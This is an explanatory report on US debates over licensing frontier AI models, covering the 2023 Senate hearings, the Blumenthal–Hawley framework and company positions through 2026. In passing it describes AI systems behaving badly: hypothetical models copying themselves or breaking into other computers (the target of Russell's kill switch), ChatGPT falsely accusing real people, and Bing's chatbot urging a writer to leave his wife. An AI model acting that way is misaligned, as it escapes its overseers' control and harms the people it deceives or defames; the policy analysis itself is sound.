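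Bengio proposed licensing as a way to control access to AI. He wanted both companies and people with access to highly capable systems to be licensed, and he compared this to the rules on who may fly a passenger jet or hold a security clearance. Developers would also have to register any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, and only license holders could obtain the code and trained parameters of the most advanced models. To keep a few licensed corporations from becoming too powerful, he suggested requiring a substantial fraction of license holders to spread the benefits of AI to the public.

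This scheme was much broader than the one Altman had described in May. Altman wanted to license the organizations that developed the most capable models, while Bengio's plan could require individual researchers to have a license to work with such models. Bengio also wanted criminal law to restrict or prohibit the development of systems with dangerous capabilities.

Blumenthal asked whether people could develop defenses against AI that acted against human interests. Bengio replied that the right regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100." He attributed the figure to "my calculations" but did not explain them at the hearing or in his written testimony. He also gave no starting probability, so nobody could tell how much risk would remain. The number is best read as an expert's guess that regulation would help a great deal.

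Bengio did not expect regulation to remove the risk, because some people would ignore the rules. He also wanted nonprofit laboratories in several allied countries to research defenses. He did not want one country to do this work alone, in case its government stopped being democratic.

### Russell's recalls and kill switch

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing and a new agency. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, wrote that effective regulation required the government to license AI providers and to register hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He did not think this had to be a heavy burden. An American restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit, he wrote, yet some 50,000 new restaurants open each year.

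His main argument for an agency was that it could change the rules without waiting for a new law. The European Union had needed to add a section to its draft AI Act because the original drafters had not been thinking about large language models.

Russell thought companies should have to show that their products were safe before selling them, but he admitted that nobody knew how to write a test that would stop only the systems that threatened human survival. In the meantime, he proposed a list of unacceptable behaviors. If a system copied itself, broke into other computers, helped terrorists build biological weapons or defamed a real person, the company would have to take it off the market until the company could show that this would never happen again.

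He expected the threat of a recall to push companies into safety research. He told the senators that no government agency could match the money going into building AI systems, so he wanted companies to spend some of it on safety. Investors had put $20 billion into eight AI organizations in the first three months of 2023, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation for the same period.

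Read literally, such a rule would have taken ChatGPT off the market, since Russell's own testimony mentioned false accusations it had made against a law professor and an Australian mayor. Russell anticipated the complaint that companies could not yet prevent such behavior and told the senators that this was "no excuse." Blumenthal raised a more practical objection from his years as a state attorney general, saying that many consumers ignore recalls, so someone would need the power to enforce them.

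Russell's kill switch proposal would have required developers to be able to shut down a system and all its copies, and to do so if it began to replicate or break into other computers. Amodei supported the idea because he expected some models to pass testing and later prove dangerous.

A kill switch would not help much against criminals who built or modified their own AI, so Russell also proposed new hardware that would refuse to run a program without evidence that it was safe. Computers generally run any program unless they recognize it as malicious. At first, the evidence of safety could be a digital signature from an approved producer, which many web browsers already check. Eventually, each program would come with a mathematical proof of safety that the hardware could verify. Criminals could not easily avoid the check by making their own chips, because chip factories cost tens of billions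 of dollars.

Digital signatures already work, but proofs would be much harder because they require an exact definition of safe behavior. Russell himself said nobody could yet write one for the most dangerous systems.

### Incident reports and open models

The witnesses agreed most readily about incident reporting, which all three favored requiring. Blumenthal pointed out that the Federal Aviation Administration collects reports of accidents and failures, whereas an AI company that discovered something alarming in its model had no duty to tell anyone. Amodei said many rules involved important tradeoffs, but he did not think this one did. Anthropic was already testing a way to warn other AI companies, but not the public, about dangers. Russell added that a recall system could not work unless companies reported what had gone wrong.

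Open-weight models were more contentious outside the hearing room. Meta had released its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within days someone had posted the full model on a file-sharing network. On June 6, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask what risks Meta had assessed before the release, how it had chosen the researchers and what it had done since to limit the damage (U.S. Senate, 2023).

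The senators acknowledged the benefits of open models, which let outsiders find and fix flaws and could keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they wrote that Meta should have expected the model to spread and had done little to prevent abuse. ChatGPT refused a request to write a note from a supposed son who needed money, but LLaMA wrote it.

VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst quoted in R Street Institute's article of the same title, called the letter a threat to open-source AI. He said open source was an easy target because officials found it hard to control and companies with closed models saw it as competition.

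By the hearing, Meta had released a second version of LLaMA with more documentation of its safety work. Bengio said he had supported open source throughout his career, but that governments should stop companies from releasing more of the largest models. Training one might cost $100 million, but someone who downloaded it could cheaply adapt it to produce propaganda. Amodei thought small and medium-sized open models were acceptable and that the risks of those already released were fairly limited, but he feared what would happen if companies kept releasing more powerful ones. Russell raised the issue of liability and compared releasing a dangerous model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a warning label.

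Nobody at the hearing spoke for Meta or for open-source developers. Amodei ran a company that sold access to a closed model, so Thierer's point about competitors applied to him, but not to the two professors. Amodei's technical argument was still sound, because Anthropic could cut off a user who misused Claude, while Meta could not cut off someone running a downloaded copy of LLaMA.

### The White House commitments

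Four days before the hearing, seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the announcement, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their models for dangers, with help from outside experts, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft, reward people who reported flaws, and develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated audio and images. Finally, they agreed to report on their models' abilities and limits, study harms to society, and use AI to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

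Blumenthal welcomed the commitments as evidence that such goals were achievable, but he called them "unspecific and unenforceable." The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) supports both criticisms. The companies promised only to give "significant attention" to the risks of biological weapons, hacking and self-replication when designing their tests, and they did not say what result would stop a release. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already available, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The document also provides for no inspector and no penalty for breaking a promise.

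Amodei wanted Congress to turn the testing commitment into law and require models to meet set standards before release. Blumenthal gave an example of why a promise to test was not enough. Anthropic had spent months working with leading biosecurity experts, but he recalled Amodei mentioning another company that had used graduate students for the same task, and both companies could say they had tested their models. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise but warned against fixing the requirements permanently, because a test that seemed reliable could later prove unreliable.

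The Biden administration described the commitments as a first step toward binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. Eight more companies signed up on September 12, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Four days earlier, Blumenthal and Hawley had announced their framework, which included mandatory licensing.

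## What did the Blumenthal–Hawley framework propose?

The framework is about one page long and has five parts, each a paragraph or two on what Congress should do or what AI companies should have to do. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) dates the text September 7, a day before the announcement date Inside Privacy gives. Blumenthal called the framework's principles "a solid starting point" in his office's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023). Opening the subcommittee's next hearing, on September 12, he said he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated the text to get comments.

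At the end of that hearing, Blumenthal said he could go down the framework and tie its proposals to remarks by Altman and other witnesses, but he did not do so, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Some links are clear from the wording or from the senators' own statements, but others are only inferred from similar ideas. The framework was already out by the September 12 hearing, so nothing witnesses said that day can be a source for it.

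### Licensing by an independent oversight body

The first part of the framework would require licenses for companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" (the senators gave GPT-4 as an example) or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.

GPT-4 was a surprising example because Altman had told Hirono in May that licensing was for much more powerful systems, not for what models could do in 2023. The senators applied his licensing proposal to a product he was already selling. The high-risk category resembles IBM's argument for regulating particular uses of AI, but that link is an inference, and IBM had mainly wanted impact assessments for such uses. By including both categories, the senators avoided choosing between Altman's approach and IBM's. They also put small startups selling face-matching software under the same regime as OpenAI.

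To get a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and adverse incident reporting. Altman, Marcus and Amodei had all asked for testing before release. The reporting requirement very likely came from the July hearing, where Blumenthal compared AI with aviation and all three witnesses agreed with him. Data governance, meaning control over how a company collects and uses data, is more loosely connected to Marcus's complaint in May that outsiders did not know what data had gone into GPT-4. Risk management is such a common requirement in regulation that its inclusion need not be traced to a particular witness.

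The oversight agency could itself audit companies that applied for licenses. Blumenthal had preferred this approach in July, while Altman had wanted auditors independent of both the company and the agency. The agency would also cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law. Blumenthal said on September 12 that he and Hawley had "a deep and abiding affection" for their powers. Both senators had been state attorneys general, and the idea more likely came from that experience than from any testimony.

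Strong conflict-of-interest rules would apply to the agency's staff, to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door" between regulators and the companies they regulate. This provision is clearly linked to the hearings, where Hawley, Marcus and Blumenthal all warned about capture. But because it covers only the agency's staff, it would not prevent the burdensome rules Marcus warned of in May, which only big companies could meet.

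The agency would also report on AI's economic effects, including on employment. In May, Blumenthal had called the loss of huge numbers of jobs perhaps his "biggest nightmare" and asked the witnesses about it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Altman replied that GPT-4 was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that he expected better jobs to replace those that disappeared. Marcus thought artificial general intelligence would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, though perhaps not for 50 years. Blumenthal said in September that the framework "very much focuses on treatment of workers" and on training, but its text mentions employment only once, as something to monitor, and contains nothing about training workers.

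### Registration or a license?

The original document, on Blumenthal's Senate website, refers to both registration and licensing. The heading calls for a "licensing regime," and the next sentence says companies "should be required to register" with the oversight body. The document then refers to "licensing requirements," which include registering information about models, and to audits of "companies seeking licenses."

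Two law firms summarized the proposal differently. Crowell's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a note to clients, said companies would have to register and also pursue a license, while Akin's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) mentioned only registration. The difference matters because officials can refuse a license but not a registration.

Crowell's reading is the better one. A company would have little reason to seek a license that nobody can withhold, and there is little sense in putting conditions on a license if failing them has no consequence. Blumenthal also spoke of "license requirements" when he announced the framework. But the text does not explicitly prohibit developing or releasing a model without a license, which is the central rule in any licensing law. It also doesn't mention revoking a license, although Graham had said in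 May that an agency should have this power and Altman had agreed.

The license also seems to apply to the company rather than to each model. All four conditions require a developer to maintain programs, without requiring its models to achieve any particular result. Altman and Amodei had both wanted tests that a model must pass before release. Read literally, the framework would let a company with a thorough testing program release a model that had done badly on the tests.

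### Liability in court

The second part of the framework would make AI companies liable when their models or systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or "otherwise cause cognizable harms," meaning harms that a court would recognize. The oversight body could enforce these rules, and injured people could sue. Hawley had suggested this private right of action to Altman in May and put it first among his own principles in June. The senators also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI, as their June bill would have done.

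Graham had argued in May for both an agency and lawsuits. If a ladder does not work, he said, its owner can sue the manufacturer, but there are also standards for making ladders. The framework likewise proposed both. It was less definite about harms that existing law does not cover, where the senators wrote only that Congress should make sure enforcers and victims could go to court.

Blumenthal and Hawley said Congress should directly prohibit sexually explicit deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference. Elections had come up repeatedly at the hearings. In May, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said that ChatGPT, when asked for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, had told voters to go to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. The link between the hearings and the proposal on child abuse material is weaker, because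 Durbin had mentioned child exploitation in May as a failure of social media law.

The ban on election interference would have been especially hard to write. Klobuchar, Hawley and two other senators introduced a bill on September 12 to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. At that day's hearing, Blumenthal acknowledged that banning anything in public discourse risked violating the First Amendment, and said this was why Congress often required disclosure instead. He saw more room to act against foreign governments, which he said the Bill of Rights did not protect.

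### National security

Under the third part, Congress would use export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to keep advanced AI models and hardware from China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations. Much of this built on existing policy. In October 2022, the Biden administration had begun blocking sales to China of some high-performance chips and the equipment to make them.

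The testimony closest to the framework's export controls is Amodei's request in July that Congress secure the AI supply chain. Hawley evidently thought the subject important, since his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists it among his main topics that day. But the two only partly match, because export controls restrict sales and transfers, while Amodei also wanted protection against theft.

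Models are much harder to keep inside a country than chips. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the September hearing that most very large models would fit on a large USB drive. A foreign company may not need to import anything, because it can rent computing power over the internet. Blumenthal pointed out this loophole himself and said cloud providers should have to know who their customers were. The framework does not mention rented computing.

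### Transparency

The fourth part would require developers to give users and companies deploying their models essential information about the models' training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, in a form that was simple to understand. In May, Blumenthal had asked whether independent laboratories should produce scorecards or something like nutrition labels for AI, and Altman called this a great idea. Marcus agreed but said the labels would depend on knowing what was in the training data. If the test questions were in that data, a high score is little evidence of how the model will handle new ones.

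The framework would give independent researchers access to the data they needed to evaluate a model. Marcus had wanted scientists to examine AI systems before release, but the senators did not specify when researchers would get access.

Users would also have a right to know when they were dealing with AI, a requirement Montgomery and Altman had both supported in May. Companies would have to watermark deepfakes or disclose them by other technical means, as seven companies had partly promised at the White House in July.

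The oversight body would run a public database with information about AI models, including significant incidents and failures that caused harm. In July, Amodei had described a narrower arrangement that Anthropic was testing, which would warn other AI companies but not the public. A public database would help customers and researchers, but a detailed report could also show people how to misuse a model. The senators did not say whether the oversight body could delay or withhold such a report.

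### Consumers and children

The fifth part would require companies deploying AI in "high-risk or consequential situations" to use "safety brakes." Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, used the same term on September 12 for an emergency stop, like a household circuit breaker, on AI that controlled an electrical grid or a water supply. He said Microsoft had been encouraging the idea, so the senators may have borrowed the phrase from the company.

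If so, the senators changed the term's meaning. Their only examples of safety brakes were telling people when AI was making decisions, particularly adverse ones, and giving them a right to human review. Neither measure would stop a malfunctioning system from shutting down a power grid. They are closer to what Montgomery said in her opening statement in May, that consumers should be able to deal with a real person if they wanted to.

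The framework would also give consumers control over how AI systems used their personal data. Altman had told Ossoff in May that people should be able to keep their data out of training and delete it easily. When Ossoff asked how that would work for information scraped from the open web, Altman said he had meant what users typed into OpenAI's products. The framework does not distinguish between these two kinds of data, although a company can delete a customer's chat history much more easily than it can find and remove every mention of that person from its training data.

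The last proposal called for "strict limits" on generative AI involving children. Ossoff had warned Altman in May that senators would look harshly on technology that harmed children. At the September hearing, Hawley pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 13 to 18, and reminded him that the chatbot had urged a *New York Times* writer to leave his wife. Smith would not commit to the change. He said that the company had fixed the problem by the next day, and that he did not want to stop an eighth grader from using AI to learn algebra. "Strict limits" could have meant either Hawley's age limit or the kind of filters Smith preferred.

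### Following one company through the framework

Suppose Congress had enacted the framework as written, and a company in Ohio planned to train a model as capable as GPT-4, sell it to banks, and later publish the weights.

The Ohio company would have to register, because the senators give GPT-4 as an example of a model that requires it. A company with a slightly weaker model could not be sure whether it had to register, because the framework sets no compute or capability threshold. On September 12, Ossoff asked whether a law should cover only the most powerful models of the moment or every model above some fixed level. The first rule would stop covering the Ohio company's model once better ones appeared, while the second would continue to cover it.

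Smith told Ossoff that people in industry, government and universities were still working on this question. He described an academic's open-source model that could do only four things well but could help create a virus that spread around the world. Such a model would not be general-purpose, so the framework would cover it only if its use counted as high-risk.

The company would next need to know whether it could start training. The licensing rules apply to companies "developing" models, which suggests that they apply well before deployment, but the framework mentions only pre-deployment tests. Ossoff asked Smith whether the license would be for training a model, selling it or deploying it. Smith mostly favored a license to deploy, perhaps with a duty to tell an independent authority when training began and ended. The framework is compatible with his version, but also with a stricter one that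 requires approval before training. The wait for approval could be long and expensive, because the agency would have no deadline for deciding.

The agency could presumably refuse a license if the company lacked one of the four required programs. It is less clear whether it could refuse because the planned model seemed too dangerous, or whether the company could appeal.

A licensed company might train a model, do the required testing and find that the model gives useful help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. The company would have to disclose essential safety information to its customers, but the framework has no standard for deciding whether it could still release the model, and does not expressly give the agency power to write one.

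If the company releases the model and a bank uses it to screen loan applications, the bank would have to tell applicants about the AI and offer them human review. The bank probably would not need its own license, because the licensing rules apply to developers, although a bank that heavily modified the model might count as one. When Ossoff asked about adding GPT to Microsoft Office, Smith likewise thought GPT would need the license, much as Boeing needs approval for a new plane before United Airlines can fly it.

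A company that published its model's weights could not make sure that people running modified copies labeled their deepfakes, and it might never hear about incidents. Publication might also break the export rules, since anyone in China could download the model. The framework does not mention open-weight models, even though Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak three months earlier.

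Suppose the bank's system starts showing applicants' financial records to strangers six months after release. The company would need a program for reporting such incidents, and significant ones would go into the public database. But the framework does not define "significant," set a deadline for reports or specify a penalty for hiding an incident. It also does not give the agency power to order a recall, which Marcus and Russell had both wanted.

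An applicant whose records leaked could sue, because the senators named breach of privacy as one of the harms. The framework leaves open whether the developer, the bank or both would be liable, and whether the applicant would have to prove carelessness. It also leaves open how much the applicant could recover and whether the company could use its license as a defense. Ohio's attorney general might also be able to sue, but the senators proposed only "considering" that power.

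If Ohio had its own, stricter AI law, a federally licensed company might argue that its license overrode the state law. IBM had asked for preemption in its written answers in June, but the framework neither preempts state law nor preserves it. Without clearer language, a court would have to work out what Congress intended.

The agency would also need money for this work. Blumenthal warned in May that companies would outmaneuver a regulator that lacked money and expertise, and in September he again called for "sufficient resources." The framework includes no budget and no fee on license holders to fund the agency.

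### What a statute would have had to define

Smith, who supported the framework, said it left questions unanswered "by design." Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said Congress would have to settle some of them before it could license companies appropriately, by defining the key elements of AI safety, responsibility and harm that companies should address before releasing their products. CSET was open to licensing, and its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

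The definition of safety would help determine whether the Ohio company could release a model that had done badly on a test. The definition of responsibility would determine whether the developer or the bank had to prevent the leak, and the definition of harm would affect which incidents the company had to report and which victims could sue.

CSET suggested the AI Incident Database, a collection of cases in which AI has caused problems, as a starting point for cataloging harms. Past incidents were a good basis for rules about harms that had already happened, such as privacy leaks and false accusations. They were less useful for defining the dangers Altman and Amodei most wanted to test for, such as a model that could help someone create a new biological weapon, because there had been no such attacks to study. CSET was also studying how market incentives and liability law could push companies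 to put people's well-being ahead of profit.

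## Which companies supported licensing, and which opposed it?

In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted the government to license the most capable AI models, and IBM did not. Google preferred to rely on existing regulators, and Nvidia wanted rules for risky uses of AI, not for building it. Meta and Stability AI, which published their models' weights, argued for open release. OpenAI has since stopped calling for licensing, while Anthropic now wants the government to be able to block a model that fails its tests.

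### The hearing on the framework

On September 12, 2023, four days after announcing the framework, Blumenthal and Hawley discussed it with Smith of Microsoft, Dally of Nvidia and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Smith gave the clearest endorsement, asking the senators to require licenses for advanced models and for high-risk uses, and to create an independent agency with real power over both.

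Blumenthal asked whether licensing and an oversight body would be enough. Smith called a licensing regime "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but said it could not address every problem. He said people need a license before they can drive a car, and a company should have to meet a similar requirement before offering a frontier model. He did not want the new agency to take over drug approvals from the FDA, so the FDA and every other regulator would also have to learn to assess AI. In May, IBM had made much the same point to argue against creating a new agency at all.

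Smith acknowledged that licensing could favor companies like his. He said Congress should not make a license so hard to get that only a few big companies could get one, or require people to have one if they did not need it. He called this one of the hard questions and did not answer it.

Hawley was more interested in what Microsoft would do that day than in future licenses. During their exchange about children and the Bing chatbot, Smith said he was not asking for trust, and added, "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed, and Smith said he had meant the one in the framework. Endorsing the framework required nothing of Microsoft unless Congress passed it, whereas the higher age limit that Smith declined to promise would have reduced its users immediately.

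Dally accepted licensing for some products but not for developing models. He said AI services in high-risk sectors could face "enhanced licensing and certification requirements" when necessary. Asked where to draw the line, he contrasted a model that chooses a medical procedure with one that controls a building's temperature. He thought the government could regulate how people used a model but would struggle to regulate how it was created, because developers could train it in another country. He also worried that heavy rules would drive the best researchers abroad.

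He called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction" and said people could stay in control by keeping a human between a model's output and anything it might damage. That safeguard makes sense for a power grid, but it does not help when the person using the model intends harm, as in Amodei's July warning about people using models to make biological weapons.

Hartzog neither endorsed nor rejected licensing. He warned against "half measures," meaning necessary steps that don't change companies' financial incentives. He included audits, assessments and certifications among them because he thought companies turned them into box-checking exercises. He praised the framework for using many different tools, but most of its license conditions were the kind of measure he distrusted.

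He wanted rules on how companies design AI, duties of loyalty and care toward the people it affects, and bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and biometric surveillance in public. He said lawmakers who went straight to guardrails never asked whether a system should exist at all. A licensing agency could decide that question only if it had the power to refuse a dangerous product, and the framework didn't make clear whether it would.

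Kennedy doubted that the Senate could write such a law yet. He said it was not nearly ready to produce a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose," and he expected baby steps instead. He suggested starting with his own short bill, which would let consumers know when AI had generated what they were seeing and who owned the system.

### The licenses Microsoft and OpenAI proposed

Microsoft had supported licensing since May 25, 2023, when *Governing AI*, its policy paper, endorsed the call Altman had made in his testimony nine days earlier. Microsoft also supported a new regulator to carry out the licensing. It proposed different rules for each layer of AI. Existing law would cover most applications, so a bank using AI to assess mortgages would have to obey the same discrimination laws as before. Developers of the most capable models would need licenses, and so would the operators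 of the data centers that ran them.

Under this plan, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, and have its own staff and outsiders test the model before release. The regulator could limit how the developer released the model, depending on the risk, and monitoring would continue afterward. Like Altman, Microsoft preferred a capability threshold but thought it would take longer to write, so it suggested starting with a compute threshold and replacing it soon.

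The data center license was Microsoft's main addition. An operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity and physical security and, in sensitive cases, know who was using the models it hosted. It might also have to report any customer whose use of computing looked like a large training run. This would help the regulator find developers who had not applied for a license, because training a frontier model requires a great many chips in one place or a fast connection between them. The framework contained nothing similar. In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) asked Congress to add the data center license and to require developers of highly capable models to use only licensed data centers.

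Smith said he supported licensing because the risks were too important, and too hard to predict, to leave to self-regulation. Developers sometimes discovered what a model could do only after releasing it to some users. He also said Congress should consider how licensing would affect open-source models, though he did not propose exempting them.

OpenAI made its most precise licensing proposal to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted on June 12, suggested that developers might need a license "to create" highly capable models. They would have to get such a license before training a model, a point Altman had left unclear in May.

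The license would apply to models likely to be more capable than "models previously shown to be safe." GPT-4 probably would not have needed one, and neither would a competitor trying only to match a model already shown to be safe. The first company to need a license would therefore usually be the one in the lead, which in 2023 was OpenAI. This weakens the simplest version of the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to shut out smaller rivals. But OpenAI did not say who would decide that an earlier model was safe, or whether a competitor could rely on that decision for a different model.

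OpenAI also suggested licensing computing providers, which would have affected Microsoft, its supplier. OpenAI supported registration of large training runs and said the government would have to keep the registration information secure.

### The companies that wanted something else

IBM stated its opposition most fully in an article by its chief executive, Arvind Krishna. He wrote that licensing would raise costs, put smaller companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and "cement the market power of a few players." Comparing AI to semiconductors, he argued that the government had never licensed the invention of a chip but had regulated when, where and how people used them.

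Krishna's comparison with chips supports IBM's position less than he suggested. He was right that nobody needs a license to invent a chip, but the controls on exports to China apply to powerful chips even when the buyer plans to use them harmlessly. An AI license would similarly depend on a model's capabilities.

Krishna wanted Congress to hold both the creators and the users of AI liable for harm. He acknowledged that this would expose IBM to lawsuits but said the risk was limited, partly because IBM mostly built models for other companies, according to *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*. In written answers to senators in June, Montgomery had said that IBM opposed a private right of action but agreed with Blumenthal and Hawley that Section 230's protection should not extend to AI.

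Google wanted existing regulators to oversee AI. Microsoft's *Governing AI* quotes a Google paper from May 2023 urging governments to "direct sectoral regulators to update existing oversight and enforcement regimes" for AI. In its comments to the NTIA, Google proposed what it called a hub-and-spoke approach, which it contrasted with a "Department of AI." NIST would supply technical expertise, and the regulators of banking, medicine and other fields would apply it. The plan would have left oversight to experts who understood the products, but like IBM's, it gave no regulator clear responsibility for a general-purpose model before a bank or hospital had bought it.

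Meta argued for open release more than it argued against licensing. When it released Llama 2 in July 2023, the company said that giving developers and researchers access to a model let them test it and find problems quickly. Stability AI, which makes an image generator whose weights anyone can download, had similarly argued in a letter dated May 13, three days before Altman testified, that open models improved safety through transparency and let more companies compete. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the May hearing lists the letter among ten outside submissions, including one from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group.

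A license to develop models would not necessarily have banned open release, but a regulator that required monitoring after release, as Microsoft proposed, would have had trouble approving a model its developer could no longer monitor.

### How far business interests explain the positions

Most of these positions suited the companies that held them. OpenAI sold access to a closed model and could meet licensing conditions more easily than a small laboratory. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, as noted in CyberScoop's *Microsoft urges lawmakers to adopt new guidelines for responsible AI*, and had built a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced chips for OpenAI's exclusive use. If developers had to use licensed data centers, some would probably rent them from Microsoft. The company anticipated this objection and wrote that other operators could qualify, including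 developers that built their own data centers.

IBM sold AI to businesses and had no chatbot to rival ChatGPT. Krishna's article against licensing also promoted watsonx, an IBM platform that helps customers track their AI systems and the data they use. Rules for high-risk uses would give banks and employers a reason to buy such a product. Nvidia sold chips to anyone building AI, and Dally told the subcommittee that more than 40,000 companies used its platforms. A rule that reduced the number of developers would also have left Nvidia with fewer customers.

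The clearest clash of interests at the September hearing was over exports. Smith suggested that the United States might let Nvidia sell chips to a country it had doubts about if they went to a licensed data center run by a trusted company, which could easily be Microsoft. Dally replied that there was no chokepoint in AI, because buyers who could not get Nvidia's chips would get others. Programmers would then write software for those chips, and the United States would lose its lead. Dally may have been right about the long run, but he was also defending Nvidia's sales.

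Google fits the pattern less well. Like Microsoft, it had closed models and a large cloud business, but it did not ask for a licensing agency. Microsoft also earned money from both closed and open models, since it was Meta's preferred partner for distributing Llama 2. According to ITIF's *Public Interest Group Offers New Liability Regime for Closed AI Foundation Models* (2024), Google, Microsoft and Meta all supported the Center for Data Innovation. That think tank had argued in May 2023 against a single AI regulator, an idea close to Microsoft's own proposal.

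Even if every company's position on licensing matched its financial interests, that would be little evidence of what its executives believed. Whether a company thought powerful models were dangerous or only wanted to keep competitors out, it would keep its weights private and ask the government to require its competitors to get licenses. Executives may also have chosen their business strategy because of their views on safety, and the strategy can then make those views easier to hold.

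A better test is whether a company keeps its position when it becomes unpopular or starts to hurt the company. That test can still mislead, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, but it is harder to pass than testifying before senators who already agree.

### OpenAI changes its answer

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz now chaired. When Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy the European Union with a heavy-handed system of prior approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous."

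The question was loaded, and a license for a few frontier models doesn't have to be heavy-handed. But Altman had enthusiastically supported a licensing agency in 2023, and his reasons for wanting one should have grown stronger as the more capable models he had in mind began to appear.

In June 2026, Altman asked Congress to pay for government testing but not to require approval, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. The outlet described this as consistent with OpenAI's earlier resistance to requiring clearance before release. His position matched what he had said in 2025, but not the license OpenAI had proposed in 2023.

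OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published that month, proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most advanced models before release. It justifies a federal role by pointing to things no company has, such as access to classified intelligence.

The evaluation would be mandatory, but CAISI could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Congress could therefore weaken the requirement without repealing it, by giving CAISI too few staff. OpenAI also wanted federal law to override "state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks," as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

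By September OpenAI had moved partway back toward its 2023 position. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee's bipartisan talks on AI safety. It also asked Congress for binding national rules, including what The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* called "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment." Such a gate would amount to a license only if a government official, rather than the company or an auditor it hired, decided which models passed.

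OpenAI meanwhile backed four California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats, and children's use of chatbots. In August it had asked the state to add rules to SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier model safety that OpenAI had originally opposed. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted that the request went against the usual assumption that companies prefer fewer rules.

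OpenAI still sought preemption. It called its approach "reverse federalism," in which states build a common standard that Congress can later adopt, and OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* still calls for "a single national frontier safety regime." The Next Web was suspicious because every rule OpenAI requested described something a well-funded laboratory already did. That is a fair reason to doubt OpenAI's motives, though a laboratory that took safety seriously would also tend to recommend its own practices.

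OpenAI changed its position on government approval but continued to support testing and disclosure. Its 2026 proposals are stricter than Altman suggested in his 2025 answer, but the June plan is weaker than a license because under it the government could not refuse permission.

### Where the other companies stand

Anthropic, by contrast, has moved toward licensing. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan in June 2026, Anthropic proposed a testing system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the Institute for Security and Technology reported. The government could block a model that failed the tests, or reverse its deployment if the company had already released it. This is close to a license for each model, and it includes the revocation power Graham wanted in 2023.

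For Anthropic it was mostly a change of emphasis, since Amodei had already asked the subcommittee in July 2023 for mandatory tests before release. He had asked for less in June 2025, when he argued in the *New York Times* for a federal standard that would make companies disclose how they tested their models. In the same article, he opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. He was willing to let a federal standard override state laws once Congress had adopted one.

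Google's position has also shifted in emphasis since 2023. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, which fits its earlier preference for national expertise and existing regulators. Meta has become more cautious about releasing models openly, a practice it defended in 2023. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as AI approached superintelligence, but he did not call for licensing.

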